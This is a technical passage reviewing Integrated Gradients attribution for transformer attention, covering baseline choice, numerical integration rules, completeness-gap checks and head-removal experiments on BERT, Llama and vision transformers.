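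AttAttr gives zero attribution to connections that matter because they are absent. Using uniform attention as the baseline partly fixes this. If the output is 1 − a, where a is the attention weight on a harmful word, and the head sets a to 0, then the attribution to a is 0 from a zero baseline but ½ from a uniform baseline over two tokens. The uniform weight over n tokens is 1/n, so the improvement shrinks as texts get longer. At 128 tokens, the attribution would be less than 0.01.

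Heads that attend mostly to a token that contributes little are a bigger problem for the uniform baseline. Suppose a head gives weight 0.98 to a separator with value 0, and 0.01 each to tokens with values 3 and 5. Its output is 0.08, so its total attribution from a zero-attention baseline is close to zero. Uniform attention would give it an output of 2.67, so the uniform baseline can assign it a large total for information it didn't pass on. BERT's heavy attention to [SEP], which contributes little in its middle layers, suggests that such heads are common. Zero attention, though odd, is probably the better baseline for identifying which heads had an effect on a given input.

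### A path through the logits

Another way to start from uniform attention is to multiply the logits by t and let softmax compute the weights. At t = 0 all the logits are equal, so the weights are uniform, and at t = 1 the head works as usual. Softmax can produce every matrix along this path, though the model may never produce it on real text.

In the toy model, logits of 1.39 and 0 give the weights 0.8 and 0.2. Halfway along the path the weights are (0.67, 0.33), close to the (0.65, 0.35) of a straight line. The endpoints are the same as before, so the total is again −3.24. But the credit now goes to the logits, and its division depends on a constant that has no effect on the model:

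| Logits | Resulting weights | First logit | Second logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | −3.24 | 0 |
| (0.69, −0.69) | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| (0, −1.39) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | −3.24 |

Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it changes the IG attributions because IG multiplies each logit's gradient by the logit itself. This happens in real models. For example, a bias in the keys adds the same amount to every logit in a row. Subtracting each row's mean before integrating removes the ambiguity. The resulting attributions, shown in the middle row of the table, match those obtained by measuring the values against their average.

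One can also follow the logit path but assign the credit to attention weights, by multiplying each weight's change at every step by its gradient. With two tokens this gives 1.62 and −4.86 again, because both paths pass through the same weights at different speeds. With three or more tokens the logit path curves. For logits of 3, 2 and 0, the middle token's weight rises from 0.33 to about 0.35 and then falls to 0.26, so its score depends partly on attention it gained and then lost along the way.

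A program also has to scale the logits by t before applying the mask. Many programs mask future or padded tokens by giving them a logit of about minus a billion. If the program also multiplies that number by t, the mask vanishes at t = 0 and every token can attend to the masked ones.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses this path to explain why a head attends to a particular token, so the output being explained is one attention weight, not the model's prediction. AttAttr doesn't address this question because it takes the attention pattern as given.

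Their method, ACC++, splits a head's logits into contributions from earlier parts of the model. Each candidate is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP, writes along one of the directions to which the attending head responds. Candidate i adds Cᵢⱼ to the logit for token j, and the candidates together add up to the full row of logits. If pⱼ(t) is the weight on token j at point t, candidate i's score for the weight on token s is

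IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ pₛ(t) × (Cᵢₛ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼpⱼ(t)) dt

The expression in brackets compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token's logit with the average it adds to all tokens' logits, weighted by the attention each token receives at that point. A candidate that raises every logit equally scores zero. This avoids the problem with the constant, because the constant is treated as a separate contribution and also scores zero.

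The toy logits (1.39, 0) could come from one component that adds (1, 1) and another that adds (0.39, −1). The first component scores 0 and the second scores 0.3, which is the whole rise in the first token's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. Ranking the components only by what they add to the first logit would put the first component on top, even though it has no effect on the weight.

Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps. They then remove candidates in order of score, recomputing the attention weight each time, until the weight drops below a threshold. The IG scores determine only the order of removal, and the stopping point depends on the recomputed weight, so an error in the scores would make the resulting set larger than necessary but wouldn't produce a false effect.

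Repeating this backwards through the model yields a circuit. For sentences in which the model must work out who receives something, the average GPT-2 small circuit had 154 connections, compared with 639 under the group's earlier method, which replaced softmax with a linear approximation. For the larger Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. It's unclear how much of the reduction comes from integrating through softmax, because ACC++ also defines the candidates more narrowly.

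### Baselines for token vectors

One can also set the baseline on the layer's input token vectors rather than on the attention matrix, as *LIG* does on BERT.

Its two main baselines, zeros and copies of the vector of the token whose output is under study, both produce uniform attention rather than zero attention. Each baseline gives all tokens the same vector and therefore the same key, so every logit in a row is equal and softmax returns uniform weights. The head's output is then the shared value vector, which is the value bias for the zero baseline and the studied token's own value for the other. Along both integration paths, the values vary together with the attention weights.

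*LIG* tests these choices for consistency. It scores the layer once as a whole and once in two stages, first from the incoming vectors to the head outputs and then from the head outputs through the MLP. It multiplies the scores of the two stages, sums over heads, and measures the distance between the result and the whole-layer scores. Both sets of scores sum to one for each output token. The test used 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text.

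In the results below, "own token" is the baseline that copies the studied token's vector. "Filled in" means an estimate replaces that token's automatic zero, and all scores are rescaled to restore the total. "Inherited" means the MLP stage starts from the head output at the beginning of the attention stage's path.

| Whole layer | Attention stage | MLP stage | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Own token, filled in | Zero | 0.769 |
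| Zero | Own token, filled in | Inherited | 0.770 |
| Zero | Zero | Zero | 0.777 |
| Own token | Own token | Zero | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token | Inherited | 0.214 |
| Own token | Own token, filled in | Zero | 0.239 |
| Own token, filled in | Own token, filled in | Zero | 0.784 |
| Own token, filled in | Own token, filled in | Inherited | 0.784 |
| Own token, filled in | Zero | Zero | 0.791 |

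Distances are comparable only within a group of rows that share the same whole-layer baseline. Within each group, changing the MLP baseline shifts the distance by at most 0.001, while changing the attention baseline shifts it by 0.007 to 0.025, so *LIG* calls the attention baseline the dominant factor. These differences are small in absolute terms, but the table lists only the three best combinations in each group, and other combinations may do much worse.

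The gap between 0.214 and the values near 0.78 probably has more to do with the residual stream than with attention. From a zero baseline, IG on the whole layer credits each token for the vector it passes to itself through the residual stream. The two-stage calculation holds that vector fixed, so it omits this credit. With the own-token baseline, the vector doesn't change in either calculation, which removes the main source of disagreement. This baseline therefore lowers the distance by ignoring what is often the largest contribution, so a low distance shows that the two IG calculations agree but not that either describes the layer correctly.

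### When early tokens dominate

The zero baseline for input embeddings has its own problem in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) applied IG to Llama-3.2 1B on a text where "Columbia" was the obvious clue for predicting "liberal". A single gradient at the actual input picked out "Columbia", but IG instead gave disproportionate scores to the first few tokens.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues plotted the size of each token's gradient at different points on the path. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell off roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens whatever they are. Farther along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern resembled the sensible one only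 near the actual input.

The gradients near the baseline were also large, probably because of layer normalisation, so they dominated the average. Llama normalises the input to each block, so shrinking all the embeddings a hundredfold leaves the first attention block's input almost unchanged. A small absolute change to a shrunken embedding then has about a hundred times its usual effect on that block.

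Part of the distortion may come from scoring each token by the length of its IG attribution vector, whereas completeness concerns the sum of the vector's entries. Large positive and negative entries cancel in the sum but both add to the length, so a token with little net effect can still rank high.

Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on six language models. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, so a more negative result is better. The table compares IG with a single gradient multiplied by the embedding. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a story passage, and in IWSLT it is to predict the last word of a translation from German.

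| Model and task | IG, 20 steps | Single gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT | −1.34 | −1.17 |

The damage varies a lot by model. IG did much worse on two of these models and about as well on Qwen, and on Gemma-3 4B's translations it beat every other method in the study. Some of that variation comes from the test itself. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, both Gemma differences nearly vanished, while the gap on Llama-3.2 3B widened to −0.77 against −1.32. The evidence of a problem therefore looks strong for Llama but inconclusive for Gemma.

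These results concern input embeddings, and AttAttr may avoid the worst of the problem. Its path starts with real token vectors and disturbs only one layer, and the residual stream keeps the later normalisation steps from magnifying tiny changes without limit. A joint path that switches off attention in every layer would be more like the input-embedding case. The check Liu and colleagues used adds little computation in either case, because an IG program already computes the gradient at every step. Printing these gradients before averaging them shows whether a few points near the baseline contribute most of a score.

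## Numerical checks: how many integration steps are needed

A program that computes Integrated Gradients evaluates the gradient at m points on the path and averages the results. This average only approximates the integral, so the scores may not add up to the change in output even when completeness holds in theory. The error depends on how many points the program uses and where it puts them.

### Four integration rules

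Let h(α) be the rate at which the output changes at point α on AttAttr's path. The integral of h from 0 to 1 is the exact total of a layer's scores. In the two-token toy model, h(α) = 2.8 + 3.92α and the total is 4.76.

Hao and colleagues use the right-endpoint rule, which splits the path into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. If h rises during a step, its final value exceeds its average over the step by about half the rise. Adding up the steps gives

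error ≈ (h(1) − h(0)) / 2m

In the toy model, the error with m steps is exactly 1.96/m. The total is 5.152 with 5 steps, which is 8.2 per cent too high, and 4.858 with 20 steps, which is 2.1 per cent too high.

The midpoint rule takes the gradient halfway through each step, and the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at its two ends. Both are exact when h is a straight line, as it is here. When h is a smooth curve, their errors fall roughly as 1/m², so doubling the number of steps cuts the error to about a quarter. The same doubling only about halves the error of the right-endpoint rule.

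Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, and with m points it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this to design a graph neural network with polynomial activation and normalisation functions. A network with three such blocks needs only four points for exact IG scores. Softmax and layer normalisation are not polynomials, so a standard transformer has no such guarantee.

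The table includes the layer normalisation example from the discussion of baselines, 3α/√(1 + 9α²). It is a harder test than the toy model because the curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, reaching 0.949 at α = 1.

| Rule | How the error falls for smooth h | Toy model, 5 steps | Toy model, 20 steps | Normalisation, 5 steps | Normalisation, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-endpoint | 1/m | 5.152 | 4.858 | 0.658 | 0.876 |
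| Midpoint | 1/m² | 4.760 | 4.760 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Trapezoidal | 1/m² | 4.760 | 4.760 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Gauss–Legendre | Faster than any power of m, if h is very smooth | 4.760 | 4.760 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Exact value | | 4.760 | 4.760 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

On the normalisation curve, the right-endpoint rule is 31 per cent too low with 5 steps and 8 per cent too low with 20. It needs 31 steps to come within 5 per cent, whereas the midpoint rule is almost exact with 5 steps. Switching an existing AttAttr program to the trapezoidal rule requires computing one more gradient, at zero attention, and giving half weight to the first and last gradients.

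The advantage shrinks in networks with ReLU activations, because the gradient can jump along the path. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2, the exact score is 1. Programs commonly set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, in which case five midpoints give 0.8 and five Gauss–Legendre points give 0.72. BERT uses a smooth activation function, so its gradients don't have these jumps.

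The choice of output also affects the error. Suppose a layer raises the logit of a two-class model linearly from 0 to 10 along the path. Every integration rule gives the exact total for the logit, even with one step. The probability rises by 0.50, from 0.5 to almost 1, mostly near the start of the path. For this change, the right-endpoint rule gives a total of only 0.25 with 5 steps and 0.44 with 20. AttAttr usually explains a probability, so this error could well occur when the model is confident.

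### Step counts in practice

Researchers have chosen very different numbers of steps, and not always to make the integral accurate.

| Study | What varies along the path | Rule | Steps | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues, general advice | Input | Right-endpoint | 20 to 300 | Enough to come within 5 per cent |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, translation model | Word embeddings | Right-endpoint | 100 to 1,000 | The network is highly nonlinear |
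| Hao and colleagues | Attention matrices of one layer | Right-endpoint | 20 | "performs well in practice" |
| Hanna and colleagues | Embeddings, between two prompts | Right-endpoint | 5 | More steps did not improve the circuits |
| Franco and colleagues | Logits of one attention row | Trapezoidal | 64 | None |

Hanna and colleagues tested nine step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it falls after a given one. With three or more steps, faithfulness was similarly high on all three tasks, and they chose five to leave a margin.

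They suggest two reasons why so few steps were enough. One is that finding a circuit may not require accurate scores, which a simple example supports. If the loss is (1 − α)², which reaches its minimum at the original prompt as Kullback-Leibler divergence does, five right-hand points underestimate the total by 20 per cent. But if every connection has the same proportional error, the ranking and the circuit stay the same.

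The other reason is that two similar prompts produce similar activations, so the gradient changes less along the path than it would from a zero baseline. In the toy model, the right-endpoint rule with 5 steps has an error of 0.8 per cent when the path starts from the head's average attention, (0.7, 0.3), compared with 8.2 per cent when it starts from zero attention. A step count that works for paired prompts may therefore be too low for AttAttr.

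A study's result can also change abruptly with the number of steps. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses attribution patching with IG on a language model with an adapter, a small set of added weights. Its main analysis uses seven steps and finds a difference in attribution similarity of 0.26. The difference was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with both two and three, and 0.31 with four. Stopping when two and three steps agreed would have given less than half of the main estimate. The difference fell from 0.31 to 0.26 between four and seven steps, so a run with more steps would be useful.

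Paths that start far from the actual input can need many more points. For IG on the word embeddings of a text model, Aghababaei and colleagues found that the approximation error levelled off at about 300 steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to the prompt embeddings of language models, used 512 points on 123 paths and 2,048 on another five. That is 28 per cent of the points needed to use 2,048 on every path. Nobody ran that larger calculation, so it is unknown how using fewer points affected accuracy.

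AttAttr uses 20 integration steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Hao and colleagues write that this number "performs well in practice", which probably means that the scores were useful, since their main text gives no integration error.

### Testing convergence in one layer

Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output and increasing m if they don't. The completeness gap makes this precise. For one layer of AttAttr, it is

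gap = (sum of all scores in all heads) − (F(A) − F(0))

The normal run already gives F(A), and F(0) takes one forward pass with the layer's attention matrices set to zero. The program computes the gap, doubles m if the gap is too large, and repeats. With the right-endpoint rule, the finer grid includes all the old points, so going from 20 to 40 steps takes only 20 new gradients.

The forward passes also show which steps cause the error. Each pass gives the output at one point on the path, so the program can compare the actual change in output over each step with the estimated change. On the normalisation curve with 5 steps, the right-endpoint total is 0.291 too low, and the first step accounts for 0.136 of this. Extra points near zero attention would therefore help most.

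To compare layers, one can divide the gap by the change in output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for graph-based models of the Earth system, where four steps recovered 99.42 per cent of a change in predicted temperature. The ratio is less useful when a layer has little net effect. With a residual of −0.7, the toy model gives the same output at zero attention and at the actual attention, so the correct total is 0. Twenty right-endpoint steps give a total of 0.098, and this gap cannot be divided by a true change of 0.

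*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a weighted absolute percentage error, which is conventionally the sum of the absolute gaps over all examples divided by the sum of the absolute changes in output. Two texts with gaps of 0.098 each and output changes of 0 and 4.76 would have a combined error of 4.1 per cent. The absolute gap is still worth reporting too, because a few texts with large output changes can dominate the average.

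A gap that doesn't shrink as m grows usually indicates a bug. For example, differentiating through the scaling of the attention matrix multiplies the gradient by an extra factor of α. In the toy model, this bug makes the total approach 2.71 instead of 4.76.

Published measurements of the completeness gap for attention matrices are hard to find. Ouyang and colleagues describe a single window in which one event's score and F(0) nearly add up to the model's output, which is encouraging but not a systematic test. Hao and colleagues' code could produce these measurements with little extra computation.

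### Errors that cancel

A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are accurate. Suppose two heads have outputs o₁ and o₂, both equal to 1, and

F = o₁² + 2o₂ − o₂²

Each head should score 1. With five right-hand points, the first head scores 1.2 and the second 0.8. The total is still exactly 2, so the gap is zero even though both scores are wrong by 20 per cent.

Comparing the scores at m and 2m steps reveals this error, because with ten steps they become 1.1 and 0.9. *GNN-VIEW* uses Pearson's correlation for this comparison and also checks the gap. Correlation alone would miss an error shared by all the scores, such as each being 8 per cent too high, but the gap would reveal it. The largest change in any single score is a stricter test than correlation.

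Some methods close the gap by construction, so it can't be used to test whether they have converged. Nguyen's IG-Lens can sum differences in output instead of gradients, which makes the total correct to about seven decimal places for any number of steps. In the gradient-based version of IG-Lens, the gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Summing output differences doesn't work for AttAttr, because they don't determine how to divide the change among thousands of attention weights.

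Completeness, unlike most of the method's axioms, depends on the number of steps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* notes that, for its own variant of IG, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance hold exactly with any number of steps. An approximation with too few steps can therefore satisfy several axioms and still give inaccurate scores.

### Computational cost

For one layer, AttAttr with m integration steps takes m forward and m backward passes between that layer and the output. Compute grows in proportion to m, but also depends on how many components vary together.

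| What varies together | Passes in each direction per text | BERT-base, m = 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components, or the input embeddings | m | 20 | 10 |
| All heads in one layer | m × layers | 240 | 320 |
| One head | m × heads | 2,880 | 10,240 |

The 240 passes for BERT-base take about as much computation as 130 full ones, because the program can skip the layers below the one it is scoring. Hao and colleagues report about one second for a text of 128 tokens on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017. Batching makes better use of the processor but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The gap test adds very little computation by comparison, at one forward pass per layer.

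Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for the one-head version of their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. A more accurate integration rule that let them halve m would save about 12 GPU-days.

Each step takes much less compute when few operations separate the variable being interpolated from the output being explained. Franco and colleagues explain a single attention weight, whose gradient has a simple formula, so their 64 steps require no further passes through the model. In the toy model, even one trapezoidal step gives 0.284 for the rise in the first weight, compared with the true value of 0.3.

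### Limits of the completeness check

The gap tests the integration for a chosen baseline, so it can't show whether the baseline was a good choice. In the toy model, the scores sum to 4.76 from zero attention and −3.24 from uniform attention, and the gap is zero in both cases. Large gradients near an unnatural baseline can also dominate the scores even when the gap is zero.

A small gap also doesn't mean that removing a high-scoring connection would change the output in line with its score. With the residual of −0.7, both connections correctly score 0, although removing either one alone would change the output. More steps would only bring the scores closer to 0. A program that assigned scores to the wrong heads would also pass this check, because the total would stay the same.

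For IG-inputs, the gap can be actively misleading, because the scores need not sum to the output difference even with exact integration. In the earlier example with y = x² and F = y², where the output rises by 1, the right-endpoint rule gives

| Steps | Score | Difference from the output change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Exact integral | 0.67 | −0.33 |

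With three steps, the integration error almost cancels the method's own error, so the score looks nearly perfect. Adding steps makes the integral more accurate but widens the gap. Comparing scores at m and 2m steps is therefore a better way to choose m for IG-inputs than picking the value with the smallest gap.

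## Removal experiments on heads and connections

The completeness gap shows whether a program has computed the integral accurately, but an accurately computed score can still be a poor guide to which heads or connections the model's performance depends on. To check this, researchers rank heads or connections by attribution, remove them in that order, and measure how quickly performance falls.

### What removal can test

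Researchers usually remove a head by replacing its output with zeros. They remove heads starting from the top of the ranking in one run and from the bottom in another. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls steeply in the first run but stays high in the second until many heads have been removed.

The result of a removal experiment depends only on the order of the scores. In the two-token toy model, AttAttr gives the connections scores of 2.72 and 2.04. Removing only the first connection lowers the output by 3.20, from 5.76 to 2.56, and removing only the second lowers it by 2.52. The ranking is correct, although neither score equals the effect of removal. The single-gradient scores, 3.84 and 2.88, also differ from these effects, but they would pass the same test because they give the same ranking.

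Removal experiments can't show that a baseline is neutral either, because the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. Zeroing both weights in the toy model lowers the output by 4.76, which matches the positive total from a zero baseline. Replacing them with uniform attention raises the output by 3.24, which matches the negative total from a uniform baseline. Each experiment favours scores computed from the same reference point, so experiments that zero heads favour AttAttr, which uses a zero baseline.

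The ranking is computed on the intact model, but a redundant head can become essential once the head that duplicates its function is removed. Removing many heads also produces activations unlike those in training, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from this mismatch rather than from lost information.

### AttAttr's tests on BERT

Hao and colleagues ran their experiments on BERT-base, fine-tuned separately on four datasets. The task in MNLI and RTE is to decide whether one sentence entails another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

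The first experiment removed heads from every layer at once, in order of attribution score. Removing the two highest-scoring of the twelve heads in each layer caused what the paper calls an extreme decrease in accuracy. Keeping only those two, which leaves 24 of the model's 144 heads, gave nearly 97 per cent accuracy.

That last figure is doubtful because it is higher than the accuracy of the intact models, and removing five-sixths of the heads should not improve a classifier this much. In the same paper, the intact models' accuracy on individual classes ranges from 65.65 per cent (on RTE) to 92.79 per cent (on SST-2), and no class on MNLI exceeds 84.94 per cent.

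A likely explanation is that Hao and colleagues scored the heads with respect to the correct label. Suppose two heads push a prediction towards "positive" and two push it equally hard towards "negative", so that the full model can only guess. Ranking the heads by their effect on the correct label's probability keeps the pair that pushes towards that label. The pruned model is then right every time, because the correct label was used to choose its heads. Removing the top heads leaves only the pair that pushes towards the wrong label. This would exaggerate both the accuracy kept with the top heads and the accuracy lost without them, but only if each text has its own ranking. The 97 per cent could also be a share of the original accuracy, or come from a selected set of texts.

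In this experiment, AttAttr separated important heads from unimportant ones much better than a ranking by "average attention scores" did. Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, so the mean of all the entries is 1/n for a text of n tokens, and a ranking by that mean would tie all 144 heads. Hao and colleagues presumably averaged something else, such as each head's largest weight, but average attention is a weak baseline in any case.

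It would be useful to remove randomly chosen heads as well, since BERT may tolerate losing many heads regardless of how they are ranked. A related experiment shows how much a random control can change the interpretation of results. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) left the model intact but excluded some heads when calculating an explanation. They kept only heads that track grammatical relations or fixed positions, then masked the words that the explanation ranked highest and measured the average fall in the model's confidence. A larger fall indicates a better explanation.

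| Heads in the explanation | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.423 | 0.404 | 0.144 |
| The same number as chosen, picked at random | 0.432 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| Chosen heads | 0.438 | 0.434 | 0.148 |

Random selection achieved 60 per cent of the improvement over using all heads on SST-2 and 73 per cent on Yelp. Without the random-selection result, a reader would credit the whole improvement to the choice of heads. Song and colleagues did not include AttAttr among their eight comparison methods, so their study gives no direct evidence about it.

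### The comparison with the Taylor score

The second experiment is closer to practical pruning. Hao and colleagues ranked all 144 heads together by their importance measure and removed them starting with the least important. The measure is averaged over 200 held-out texts, so it can't leak the answer for any particular test text to the model, provided the held-out texts are separate from those used to test accuracy.

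They compared AttAttr with the older measure from Michel and colleagues, known as the Taylor score. The two performed similarly over much of the range. The largest reported difference came on MNLI with only 10 per cent of the heads left, about 14 in all, where AttAttr kept roughly 60 per cent accuracy and the Taylor score roughly 40. (The paper's text and the caption of its graph assign the red line to different methods, so these numbers rest on the statement in the text.)

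MNLI has three classes, so guessing gives about 33 per cent accuracy, while the intact model reaches about 83 per cent. Pruning by AttAttr's ranking therefore preserved roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing, and pruning by the Taylor ranking preserved about an eighth. The difference is clear, but neither model is of much use at this level of pruning.

It is tempting to credit this to integration, but the two scores differ in four ways.

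| | Taylor score | AttAttr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One, at the actual attention | Average of 20, starting near zero attention |
| Summary of a head | Sum over its connections | Its largest connection |
| Sign | Absolute value for each text | Sign kept |
| Output | Loss | Probability of the correct label |

AttAttr's gain over the Taylor score could come from how the two methods treat signs rather than from integration. Pruning by the Taylor score keeps harmful heads until late, whereas pruning by AttAttr removes them early, which better preserves accuracy.

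The ranking of heads also depends on whether the score uses the gradient of the loss or of the probability. In a two-class model that gives the correct label probability p, the slope with respect to the logit has size 1 − p for the loss and p(1 − p) for the probability. For a text that the model gets badly wrong, with p = 0.1, these are 0.9 and 0.09. Such texts therefore influence the ranking far more under the Taylor score, which uses the loss, than under a score that uses the probability, although the heads active on them may contribute little to the model's accuracy.

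Taking the maximum of a head's connection scores probably hurts AttAttr's results. If a head has two connections that score 0.3 and −0.3, their effects cancel to a first approximation, so removing the whole head should change little. Summing the scores gives 0, which matches this small effect better than the maximum of 0.3.

Integration should help most on texts where the model is confident. At p = 0.99, both slopes are about 0.01, so a single gradient gives the text almost no weight. Integrating along AttAttr's path instead gives scores that add up to 0.49 if the probability at zero attention is 0.5. An accurate classifier is confident on most texts, so integration may well have contributed to the gain, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

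Running the pruning experiment with both m = 1 and m = 20 integration steps would isolate the effect of integration. With one step, Hao and colleagues' formula uses only the gradient at the actual attention, while the maximum, the sign and the output stay the same. The one-step run would need a twentieth of the computation of the 20-step run. Their comparison covers only complete methods and omits this variant.

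Their third method ranked heads by the fall in accuracy when each one was removed, but did much worse than AttAttr. This may be partly because many heads probably tied, since accuracy on 200 texts can only change in steps of half a percentage point and removing one head seldom changes the predicted class. Recording the change in the correct label's probability would be a stronger test. It would give the exact effect of removing each head and take 145 forward passes per text, whereas AttAttr takes 240 forward and 240 backward passes. It would still miss redundant heads, which AttAttr can detect within a layer.

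### Similar tasks, similar heads

Hao and colleagues also tested whether the same heads matter on different datasets by plotting each head's importance on one dataset against its importance on another and computing Pearson's correlation. Head importance was strongly correlated among MNLI, RTE and MRPC, but the important heads on SST-2 differed from those on RTE and MRPC. They conclude that fine-tuning for similar tasks adapts the same subset of heads.

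The pattern is plausible, but the input format could also explain it. MNLI, RTE and MRPC all present two sentences with a separator between them, while SST-2 presents one. A head that compares words across the separator cannot do so on SST-2, whatever the task. A sentiment task on pairs of reviews would help separate the effect of the task from that of the format. All four models also started from the same pretrained BERT, so some of the shared importance may predate fine-tuning. Pearson's correlation is also sensitive to extreme values, so if most heads score near zero, a few large scores can determine it.

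In the attribution trees for MNLI, connections were mostly short in layers 1 and 2 and again in layers 6 to 8, then longer in the top three layers. In the trees for SST-2, the distance between connected words grew steadily with the layer number. Hao and colleagues infer that BERT first processes each sentence of a pair separately and then matches the two. This fits the data, though the rule against repeating a pair within a tree also affects which connections appear in the lower layers.

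Inserting high-scoring word pairs into other texts also often changed the model's predictions, which suggests that the scores can be used to find patterns that a model relies on too heavily.

### Commonsense links in BERT

In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used the same integral, with a zero baseline and 20 steps, to study whether BERT answers everyday questions for sensible reasons. Their main dataset, CommonsenseQA, has five possible answers to each question. The question contains a concept such as "bird", and the correct answer is a concept connected to it in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Two of the wrong answers are also connected to the question's concept, so the connection alone doesn't identify the correct answer.

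BERT processes the question together with each answer in turn and picks the answer with the highest output. For every head, Cui and colleagues found the answer whose words had the strongest link to the question's concept, and counted how often the model chose that answer. As a control, they did the same with the link from the answer to [CLS]. The table gives the average over the twelve heads of the top layer, where chance is 20 per cent.

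| Measure of link strength | Link to the question's concept | Link to [CLS] |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 45.87% | 18.85% |
| Attribution score | 35.67% | 29.83% |

Cui and colleagues take this as strong evidence that BERT relies on commonsense links. But by their description, the classifier reads only the last layer's [CLS] vector, so these attribution scores, which belong to other rows, should all be exactly zero. The reported scores must come from a different layer or from a calculation that differs from the printed formula.

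The attention weights have a similar problem. They can correlate with the prediction because they depend on token vectors that also influence [CLS], but the connection itself has no effect in the last layer. The high overlap is consistent with BERT having combined the two concepts in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that the model used this connection.

Some overlap between attribution and prediction is expected even in an earlier layer because, by completeness, an answer with a high output tends to have high scores somewhere. It is therefore more likely to have the highest score when answers are compared on any given link.

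Their removal experiment avoids some of these problems because it changes the model. They ranked the heads in each layer by how well their attribution scores picked out an answer, then replaced the heads' outputs with zeros. Accuracy fell much faster when they started with the top-ranked heads, so those heads are evidently important. But removing a head removes all its connections, including those that feed [CLS], so the experiment can't show that the commonsense link was what mattered. A direct test would zero only the weights between the answer and the question's concept, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing equally strong links to other words.

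### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Experiments on these models usually remove pixels rather than heads. A method produces a map that scores each pixel, and a program blacks out the pixels in order, starting with the highest scores. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed. A lower score is better, and a score of 13 means that the probability averaged roughly 13 per cent as the image disappeared. The deletion score tests the finished map, so it depends on both the attention scores and how the method processes them.

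Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, interpolate both the image and the last layer's attention matrices, which start from zero as in AttAttr. Ten steps for each give a grid of 100 points. At every point they multiply each layer's attention matrix by its gradient, entry by entry, and combine the layers into one map. A second version also interpolates the attention matrices of the second-to-last layer, which gives 1,000 points. The result is no longer strictly an IG score, and completeness doesn't apply to it.

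In *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, Yuan, Li and colleagues treat attention matrices as the transition probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts from the attention of [CLS] in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer it stays on the same token with probability ½, to represent the residual stream, and otherwise follows the attention weights averaged over heads. Yuan and colleagues then multiply the result by the average gradient with respect to the last layer's attention, keeping only positive values.

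The path runs from a black image to the real one in 20 steps, and the network recomputes its attention at every step. This makes the method quite different from AttAttr. It is closer to internal influence, since it doesn't account for how much the attention changed.

Both studies tested simpler versions of their own methods on the base-sized vision transformer, ViT-B.

| Study | Version | Deletion score |
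|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Ordinary IG on the image | 17.90 |
| Barkan and colleagues | Interpolating last-layer attention only | 18.19 |
| Barkan and colleagues | Interpolating the image only | 16.31 |
| Barkan and colleagues | Interpolating both | 13.12 |
| Barkan and colleagues | Both, plus attention in the layer before the last | 12.38 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Complete method | 13.07 |
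| Yuan and colleagues | One gradient instead of the average | 13.96 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Average gradient, without the random walk | 15.91 |

The version of Barkan and colleagues' method that most resembles AttAttr, with only the attention interpolated, had the worst deletion score. They write that interpolating internal activations does better than interpolating the image alone. That holds on most measures for the convolutional network they tested, but on ViT-B the image-only version scored better on six of the eight measures. The large improvement came from combining the two paths. It's unclear how much of that improvement is due to integration, because the ablation has no version that uses a single gradient at the actual image and attention.

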